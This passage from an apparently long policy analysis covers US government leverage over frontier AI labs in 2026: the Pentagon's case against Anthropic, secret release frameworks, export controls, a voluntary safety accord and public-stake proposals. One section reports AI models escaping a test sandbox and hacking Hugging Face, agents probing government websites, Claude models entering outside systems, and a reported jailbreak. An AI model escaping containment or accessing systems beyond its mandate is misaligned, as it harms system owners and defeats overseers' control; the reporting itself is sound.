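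Neither demand would have given the government shares in Anthropic or seats on its board, and nothing in Rozenshtein's analysis suggests that the act lets a president take over the company. The government would have used the act to compel Anthropic to supply it, and a company that defied an order could face criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days. He also thought the uncertainty might be the point, because Hegseth needed only a threat credible enough to change the company's behavior, but Anthropic did not give in.

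### A new supplier, then a rule for all of them

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted the principle of lawful use that Anthropic had refused, but said its agreement included safeguards. In an internal memo that soon leaked, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater". He thought the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported regulation and had held to its limits. In March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added explicit wording to their agreement against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

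OpenAI therefore got a written limit on one of the two subjects that Anthropic had fought over. This may be partly because it was negotiating just after the Pentagon had dropped a supplier. A lab that made the same request in January, while the Pentagon still had Claude, might have had less bargaining power.

In May the Pentagon reached AI agreements with eight companies, but not with Anthropic. In June the administration addressed suppliers' control in general, issuing a national security memorandum that barred suppliers from disabling or altering AI systems without approval.

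This rule changes less than it seems to for the kind of system that started the dispute, because Anthropic already cannot change a model or switch it off after delivering it to the Pentagon. To upgrade it, the company has to supply a new model, which the department tests before use. A lab that runs a model for the government on its own computers could otherwise change it overnight, and the rule takes away that power. The rule also applies to labs that never quarreled with the Pentagon.

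Meanwhile the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. On April 7 the company announced that it would deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials beforehand, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei held what Anthropic described as productive talks with senior White House officials. News reports from around that time, which Lin cited, said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had declared a month earlier that it could not trust the company.

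### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Congress had given one appeals court exclusive authority to review decisions under one of them. Anthropic therefore sued in both California and Washington on March 9, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

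In California, Lin suspended the measures on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

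The D.C. Circuit also asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The law firm Jones Walker noted that Lin had treated this point as decisive in Anthropic's favor. At oral argument on May 19, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said the government could simply not buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

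Lin issued her final ruling on the merits on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing before imposing the penalty. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid defense contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not, which the government did not rebut. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version before delivering it, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government was left with its distrust of Anthropic, which it linked in its own papers to the company's hostile tone in the press.

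Lin thought officials' conduct also contradicted their stated fear. A few days before the ban, Hegseth had talked about forcing Anthropic to supply the military. Michael was still negotiating the day after the formal designation, and the White House later discussed working with the company on Mythos. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. He relied on Anthropic's own account of how it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation had left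 the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

Lin had considered incidents like these less significant. One refusal occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In her account, the operational dispute was a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in that situation.

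The two laws also define the risk differently, which explains part of the disagreement.

| | Section 3252, on defense procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotaging, maliciously adding functions to or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotaging, maliciously adding functions to, extracting data from or otherwise manipulating a product |
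| Court's view of the motive for the ban | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Outcome | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

The D.C. Circuit majority read "manipulate" to include skillfully arranging or controlling something, even without bad intentions. On that reading, as CCIA quotes the opinion, the issue is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law for hostile actors who subvert systems by deception, and that the majority had extended it to any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

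Henderson's reading fits Anthropic better, because the company had put its restrictions in writing and the Pentagon had known about them for years. But the majority raised a valid concern about the technology that Lin's finding on delivered models does not resolve. A lab does most of its work on a model before delivery, and officials cannot learn from tests alone how the model will behave in every future operation. Lin noted, however, that the Pentagon never explained in the record why its own testing would be inadequate.

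Under the rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin ruled against the broader ban on federal agencies using Claude and the commercial boycott. The Justice Department had already given up much of Hegseth's original announcement. Its lawyers told Lin that contractors could go on using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to a law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

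On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

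### How the forestalling view reads the case

People who think cooperation prevents a takeover can point to OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's principle, kept its business and received no penalty. The government did not seize Anthropic either. It replaced Anthropic with another supplier and soon had agreements with eight suppliers.

The earlier cost comparison left out the option of replacing the supplier. In that example, a state facing a reluctant lab chose coercion, at a total cost of 13, over a takeover, at a cost of 30. If a comparable model is on sale and switching to it costs less than 13, the state does better to switch than to coerce the lab or take it over. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests switching was inconvenient but manageable.

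But the other labs' cooperation made Anthropic's refusal tolerable to the Pentagon. Hegseth told Amodei that he had other suppliers, and Rozenshtein noted reports that xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. If all the labs had refused together, Hegseth would have had to give way or find a way to compel them. On this reading, OpenAI's agreement may have done more to protect Anthropic from compulsion than Anthropic's own two years of service.

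The government can replace a lab only while the alternatives are good enough. Officials badly wanted Anthropic's Mythos model, and within weeks of calling the company a threat, the government was talking to it about collaboration. Nobody proposed buying the company to get the model. Because Anthropic had offered access voluntarily, this is modest evidence that cooperation forestalls nationalization, but officials never had to decide what they would do if it refused.

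### How the hastening view reads it

The view that cooperation hastens nationalization better explains why Anthropic was the lab in trouble. Anthropic's bans on some uses of Claude mattered to the Pentagon because the military already used the model, and the Pentagon made its demand when it wanted to deploy Claude more widely. Cooperating had also given Anthropic military business that it could lose.

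Hegseth's January strategy complicates this explanation because he wanted the lawful-use term in every AI contract. A newcomer with two similar bans would have faced the same demand. Anthropic's long service exposed it to the penalty, but there is little sign that this service caused the demand.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is more worrying for cooperative labs. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests and controls what goes into the next version. If the power to shape a model is enough to create a supply-chain risk, whatever the company's motives, then OpenAI and Google have that power too. They are protected because the Pentagon finds their terms acceptable, which may change with the terms or with the secretary of defense. The Pentagon must still determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, so not every restriction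 makes a supplier a risk under the ruling. But the majority was willing to defer heavily to that determination.

The government said in its filings that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever rights the Pentagon had under the contract. Lin concluded that, if so, accepting the terms on February 27 would not have been enough to spare Anthropic the measures. That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, which offered to spare Anthropic if it accepted, and the government may have overstated its argument to win the lawsuit. Still, a lab cannot rely much on a bargain if the government later argues in court that accepting it would not have protected the lab.

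The state did not clearly gain more control over Anthropic. The company lost customers and spent months in court, but it kept its two bans, its shareholders and its management. By excluding Claude, the Pentagon gave up some of its leverage as a customer. The state gained control mainly over the suppliers that stayed, which accepted contracts on the Pentagon's terms and then came under the June rule against altering their systems. That is closer to the soft nationalization that Cheng and Katzke described than anything the government did to Anthropic.

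### What two companies can show

Anthropic, a large supplier, openly defied the Pentagon in 2026, during a military conflict, and the government did not try to buy or seize it. A single serious refusal therefore does not always lead to nationalization. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI cannot show that cooperation prevents a takeover, because neither company was taken over.

The comparison also does little to explain the penalty, because the companies differed in more than their answer to Hegseth. Amodei had spent weeks publicly opposing the uses the Pentagon wanted to allow. Lin found that this criticism, rather than the refusal alone, brought on the punishment. She thought the evidence plausibly suggested that officials would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after making an example of it. The D.C. Circuit thought the refusal alone explained the exclusion. If Lin is right, a lab might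 keep its limits by negotiating in private, but on the D.C. Circuit's view, public silence would not have prevented Anthropic's exclusion.

Contractors seem likely to keep quiet in either case. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that the September decision could make them more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. Future disputes would then be harder to learn from, because one resolved in private leaves no court record, whether the lab gives way or wins.

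The financial cost of refusing is also uncertain. Government lawyers cited reports of Anthropic's rising revenue in April and June 2026 as evidence that the designation had done little damage. Lin gave those reports little weight because her injunction had been in force since March. Anthropic estimated that it would lose billions in revenue if no court intervened, but Anthropic was the party asking the court to intervene.

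A lab that refused the Pentagon's terms without public comment would be a more useful comparison, as would one that refused when its model had no close substitute. In the second case, the government could not switch suppliers and would have to either accept the lab's limits or override them.

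## From voluntary testing to government influence over releases

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how the military could use a model it had already bought. In the following months, officials also began to influence when companies released new models to everyone else. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let government scientists test their models before release, but the terms left release decisions to the companies. By the summer of 2026, both companies were negotiating with the White House over launches.

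Paul Triolo forecasts a staged escalation in which each voluntary step becomes binding and prepares for the next. Other observers think voluntary steps take the place of binding ones. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, complained that President Trump's June order created the framework for a workable system of regulation but failed to make it mandatory.

### Testing spreads to more labs

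President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make labs report their safety tests, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The voluntary testing agreements survived the change of president, and in 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them. The Commerce Department put up a web page promoting the additions and took it down shortly afterward. The Cairo Review links the removal to a debate among officials over how to respond to Anthropic's Mythos model without a clear legal framework.

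The agreements covered more companies but gave the state little capacity of its own. The government's testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had an operating budget of $15 million. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the center needed $84 million a year to do the work Trump's AI Action Plan had given it.

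When the administration wanted more say over models in 2026, it relied mainly on the NSA and export law, neither of which depended much on the testers' work. This is some evidence against the argument that testing builds the means for state control.

### The order of June 2

In late May, Trump withdrew a first version of his executive order, whose leaked text reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model. The order he signed on June 2 gave it 30 days. If the report about the leaked text is right, opponents of regulation inside the administration could still win concessions.

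The labs had supplied the idea of staged release, which the order turned into a standard procedure with the government taking part. The America First Policy Institute describes the order as a response to a new industry norm and gives the example of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, which lets vetted defenders use a model before the public can. Anthropic had released Mythos to selected partners in April.

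The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to do two things. They had to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack, which the director of the NSA would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers, under which a lab could

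- ask whether a model it was still developing was covered,
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't limit how long the partners-only stage may last, so a lab could give the government its full 30 days and still face a request to delay the public launch. The government also helps choose the partners, which gives it some control over who the lab's customers are. Cheng and Katzke list control over customers as a separate tool of soft nationalization.

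Another clause states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasted this approach with Biden's "top-down" rules and described Trump as working hand in hand with industry. According to an analysis in Just Security, the disclaimer is unsurprising because the order cites no law that would permit compulsory licensing. The analysis predicted that courts would immediately stop officials who tried to impose it without plausible backing from Congress.

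### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, using a power his department already had, notified Anthropic that it could not provide its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign persons. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company needed a license for each such release, even to a foreign citizen living in the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and restored them on July 1.

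The controls apparently resulted from a complaint by Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models. It reportedly warned officials about a possible "jailbreak", a way of tricking Fable 5 into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify a broad restriction. The Cairo Review concludes that a few cloud companies may become quasi-regulators, since they can see how customers use the models and government officials listen to them.

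Anthropic had done most of what people who think cooperation forestalls nationalization recommend, including submitting models for testing and briefing officials on Mythos in advance. This did not prevent the most forceful government intervention that any American lab has faced over a release.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not very frightened of the model and that the controls continued the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic. It calls them the "worst version" of a licensing system because the government acted after the launch and without stated rules. Anthropic had itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, so it objected to how officials used such a power.

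Poor preparation may explain the controls as much as malice does. Axios reported that government and industry had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to cause alarm. A person familiar with the dispute thought a standard for measuring severity might have made the controls unnecessary. Biden's order had required labs to share test results on this kind of weakness. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired experts. He called the outcome an "almost vibes-based system" of approval, PYMNTS reported.

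On that account, repealing a binding rule did not leave the labs freer, because officials still wanted to intervene when a model alarmed them and used cruder means to do it.

### OpenAI's delayed launch

Two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. It had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities in advance, and they asked the company to start with a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with the government. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 Sam Altman announced the limited preview, calling it "bad news" because the company had planned to give everyone access that day.

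OpenAI also objected publicly, saying it did not want official vetting of this sort to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch, but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Altman, who by then had strong reasons to stay on good terms with officials, told CNBC that the process had been very productive.

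The restriction on GPT-5.6 only partly settled whether Anthropic had been a special case. Officials clearly wanted a say over other labs' models too, but they made a request to OpenAI rather than giving it an order, as they had with Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, considered the question settled.

This comparison is more useful for judging the two views of cooperation than the one over Pentagon contracts, because both labs had a powerful new model and faced the same administration within a month.

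| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Government's action | Export controls | Request for a limited release |
| Timing | After public launch | Before public launch |
| Length | 19 days | About two weeks |
| Effect on customers | Lost models they were already using | Waited for a new model |

OpenAI's cooperation probably earned it gentler treatment. No customer had to rebuild a product overnight, and the company was never under a legal order. But it waited almost as long as Anthropic did, and officials could ask for the delay because OpenAI had told them about the planned release. It is also hard to say how free OpenAI was to refuse, because a lab that had just watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market might well treat a request as an instruction.

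### A rulebook for participants only

Both episodes took place before the voluntary framework existed. Officials finished it at the end of July and described it to a handful of companies on August 4. The White House decided not to publish it, and only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Some of the framework's terms became known anyway. Companies can submit closed models, whose inner workings they keep private, and the government reviews them under agreed security conditions. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models once a developer has released them. A source familiar with the discussions said the framework depended on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The Daily Signal's *Trump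 Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) cites people familiar with the August meeting who said officials might later extend the framework to open models.

Semafor reported a worry in the industry that secrecy would undermine the voluntary program, because companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer without knowing what they were volunteering for. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected on the public's behalf: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

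Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test would help developers train models to pass it and might help attackers. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep the tests classified but publish a threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether to expect a review.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of presidential power, sued for the documents on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without congressional oversight. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to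 Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The refusal came with an index of what the government was holding back, and the index is revealing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

- The framework itself takes up seven pages and has the date July 31.
- A draft of the executive order from May 24, also seven pages, is the only record the government identified on its legal authority for the program.
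- The other 28 records are messages to labs, nearly all of them emails, naming the partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

The messages run from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited preview, to September 17. By then GPT-5.6 had been on general sale for two months, so the later messages probably concern newer models. If so, what Altman called bad news in June had become routine by September. The government's reason for withholding the messages shows that it drew up the lists of partners from confidential customer lists that the labs had submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

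### Whether it amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has made the fullest argument that the United States now has de facto licensing, in which labs effectively need the government's consent to release a model although no statute requires it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step created such a system but argues that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

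Conner's organization has long opposed Trump, but people with very different politics reached the same conclusion. When Trump signed the order, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, predicted that the voluntary program would amount to involuntary approval. By June 26, its author considered the prediction correct. Adam Thierer, a free-market critic of partnerships between government and AI companies, told Semafor that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

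An ordinary licensing system has published criteria, a deadline for a decision, a penalty for acting without permission, and a way to appeal. The arrangement for AI models has something like the penalty, because the government can impose export controls on a lab whose release it dislikes. It lacks published criteria, and the June order provides neither a deadline for public release nor an appeal. Anthropic needed licenses to serve foreign users during the 19 days of export controls, but at other times a lab needs the government's goodwill, which is harder to define than a license.

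Conner suggests how a president could abuse this. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats. They could delay one lab's model while letting through one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank in Florida, worries that an administration that can hold up a lab's revenue could extract concessions, including over what a model may tell its users. These cases are hypothetical, and neither source has evidence that any has happened.

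Keeping the process voluntary also protects it from legal challenges. Just Security may well be right that judges would strike down a permit system without a statute behind it, but a lab that agrees to wait has received no order to challenge in court. It would also be suing officials whose help it will need with the next model.

Several important facts are still unknown. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. No one knows what would happen to a lab that refused, and no lab appears to have publicly launched a model after officials asked it to wait. If one did so without consequences, the claim of de facto licensing would look much weaker.

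### Agents on government websites

Control over releases does not prevent harm that a model causes before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, with their safeguards reduced, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models escaped and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions on the internet by two OpenAI models between July 9 and July 13, according to The Daily Signal. Officials had just finished negotiating over GPT-5.6, but one of the models involved in the incident was a different, unreleased model.

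On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had also used several government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents had looked at public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and at Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had reached private information or changed anything at the commission.

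More seriously, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a simple hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department said its site and databases were unaffected. Transluce also found suspicious activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at some state governments, though it could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI. Former officials had warned in August that government systems might face accidental intrusions of this kind (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

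The damage was slight, but the incident gave any administration that wanted to take control of a lab a very strong reason to do so. A private company had lost track of what its own systems were doing, and those systems had apparently tried to break into a federal website. In June, a reported jailbreak had been enough for the government to impose export controls.

### The White House Accord

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The website incident may have been only a small part of the reason. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord to a series of disclosures by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering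 other organizations' systems without permission.

The accord is two pages long and asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training as well as after release, including whether it hacks into systems it was not meant to enter.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
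3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

A review of finished models would miss the period before release, when the Hugging Face breach occurred. The first layer covers that period, but the companies hire the auditors, and the reports go to the companies' own boards.

The White House announced no penalties or means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also doubted that outsiders could examine such complex models, although the agreement relies on outside auditors. Self-policing had already failed once at OpenAI, one of the six companies. The New York Times reported on the day of the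 signing that OpenAI had ignored its own employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face breach.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft takes part in the government's testing program. Whether they refused or the White House never asked them, a large AI company can evidently go without signing.

The administration followed up through its AI task force, which adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On December 3 the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and for the first time agreed on dates.

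| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

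In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the last item commits the companies only to try. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every December deadline by hiring some people and publishing a plan.

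The task force looks more like a security body than an industry regulator. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is a vice chair. A lab that misses a deadline doesn't break the law, but it disappoints officials who can affect its contracts and its standing as a supplier.

### Ratchet or substitution

The steps differ in who proposed them, whether a lab could refuse, and whether they lasted.

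| Step | Proposed by | Could a lab refuse? | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting order, 2023 | President Biden | No | Yes, in January 2025 |
| Testing agreements, from 2024 | Government institute and labs, by agreement | Yes | No, and more labs joined |
| Executive order, June 2, 2026 | White House, following the labs' own practice | On paper | No |
| Export controls, June 12 | Commerce Department, after Amazon's reported warning | No | Yes, within three weeks |
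| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 | The administration | On paper | Ended with the July launch |
| Unpublished framework, August | White House | On paper | No |
| Accord, September 29 | White House with six companies | Yes | No, and it gained deadlines |

The government reversed both of the steps that had legal force, while the voluntary arrangements survived and grew. Voluntary steps therefore did not simply become lasting law. Labs can accept the voluntary arrangements, and officials can expand them without asking Congress or defending them in court.

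Both that pattern and the politics of the autumn favor substitution. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked on. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House AI task force. Lawmakers had introduced bills that would require audits, incident reports or a way to shut models down, but the companies could now answer that they had already promised audits.

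The accord allows that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was a start and that more would follow. Once six companies have auditors and board committees, a law requiring them would cost those companies little and might burden smaller competitors more. The six could then have a commercial reason to support it.

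Substitution mostly leaves the labs more independent in their internal safety work, since the accord lets them choose their auditors and write their own minimum standards. But the government has gained influence over releases that it did not have in 2024. Officials delayed one lab's launch, withdrew another's models, and continued to approve lists of early customers for months. A statute might have given the government more formal power while also giving labs a deadline, a stated threshold and access to a judge.

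The labs invented staged release, told officials about their models in advance and handed over lists of customers, and each of these forms of cooperation made it easier for the government to influence a launch. But the Commerce Department could have imposed the June 12 controls without any of this help, even on a lab that had never spoken to a government tester.

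## Government shares in AI companies and the calls for public ownership

Officials gained their influence over model releases without acquiring any shares in the labs. A public argument over whether the government should own some of the labs' stock began in June 2026. Sam Altman had suggested the idea to the Trump administration more than a year earlier, according to a report carried by ArcaMax.

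### The Intel precedent

The Washington Times (2025) reported that in the summer of 2025 President Trump was demanding better results from Intel and had called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. That August the government acquired 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, but in Trump's account, quoted by Quartz (2026), he told Tan to give the country 10 percent for free, and Tan agreed.

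The two versions are compatible because the government paid with money it had already planned to give away. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* explains that the administration often took shares in return for federal funds that originally came with no ownership conditions. Kevin Hassett, then Trump's chief economic adviser, defended the Intel deal by citing "very, very special circumstances", meaning the subsidies under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that supports American chipmaking. CBS News reported that both sides described the stake as passive. They set no date for selling it, and the terms let the government expand it.

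By May 2026 the Intel shares were worth more than $50 billion, over five times what the government had put in, and Trump told Fortune that he should have asked for more. His administration had also taken shares, warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) or golden shares in many other companies. *The Trump administration is taking stakes in more companies* (Schatz, 2026) put the total at close to $30 billion across dozens of firms. That figure presumably counts what the government committed, since the Intel stake alone was worth more.

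Intel was struggling and was due to receive subsidies that officials could convert into stock. The frontier labs raise their money from private investors and have no comparable grants. To own part of a lab, the government would have to buy shares, receive them as a gift, as Altman proposed, or take them by law, as Senator Bernie Sanders proposed.

### Altman's gift and Sanders's levy

OpenAI set out its idea in an April 2026 policy paper, which called for a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. AI companies would donate equity, which industry sources put at 1 to 5 percent, according to Nolan's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026). Taxpayers would pay nothing. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that the administration would probably still need authorization from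 Congress to hold the shares, or would have to place them in a government-affiliated body.

Sanders announced his bill on June 2 and released the text on June 18. The bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. His staff's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, defines these as companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, so the tax would reach far beyond the frontier labs. Companies that also run other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from the AI business.

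A commission of seven would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party. The members would include representatives of labor, AI safety, privacy and public safety. The commission would vote the shares, and Nolan reported that the government would also be represented on the companies' boards. Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

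On June 5, between Sanders's announcement and the release of the text, Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", making it a partner in the AI revolution. He also said that he and Sanders were in some respects not far apart on economics. He expected to meet technology companies soon to discuss what a partnership might look like.

The most specific offer became public at the start of July. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was floating the idea that each leading AI company give the government a 5 percent stake. OpenAI was then waiting for officials to clear GPT-5.6 for general release. Nothing public connects the offer with the delay, and Altman had been promoting the idea for more than a year. But if the government had accepted, the same administration would have held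 shares in OpenAI while influencing when the company could sell its products. If only OpenAI had given shares, officials would also have had a financial reason to favor it over its rivals, which is an argument for Altman's idea that every leading lab should contribute.

A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had never discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). In its economic policy work, however, Anthropic had proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

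On September 28, TIME asked Trump whether he would nationalize the frontier labs. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' activity on government websites three days earlier, and the companies signed the White House Accord the next day. Trump said no, although the disclosure had given him a new reason to take control of a lab. Asked why the government did not take shares in the labs as it had with Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." TIME published the interview on October 1. Trump also talked about profits and, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, threatened the companies with penalties if their agents breached government systems.

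Discussion of the idea continued after the interview. On November 12, International Business Times' *Trump's Corporate Investments Find Unexpected Fans Among Democrats* (2026) reported that some Democrats were considering their own version of Trump's corporate investments, while others questioned how he had negotiated them and which companies benefited. As of early December, the government had not announced a stake in any frontier lab.

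### What the government would get for its shares

In June 2026 private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion. The table is based on a price of $850 billion, an assumed population of 340 million, and a hypothetical public fund that pays out 5 percent of its value each year, as Sanders's bill requires.

| Stake in OpenAI | Value of the stake | Value per resident | Yearly payment per resident |
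|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $8.5 billion | $25 | $1.25 |
| 5 percent | $42.5 billion | $125 | $6.25 |
| 50 percent | $425 billion | $1,250 | $62.50 |

Altman's 5 percent would pay each American about the price of a sandwich once a year. Sen. Bernie Sanders promises a first payment of more than $1,000 each from a fund covering the whole industry. His office expects that fund to be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Five percent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 per person.

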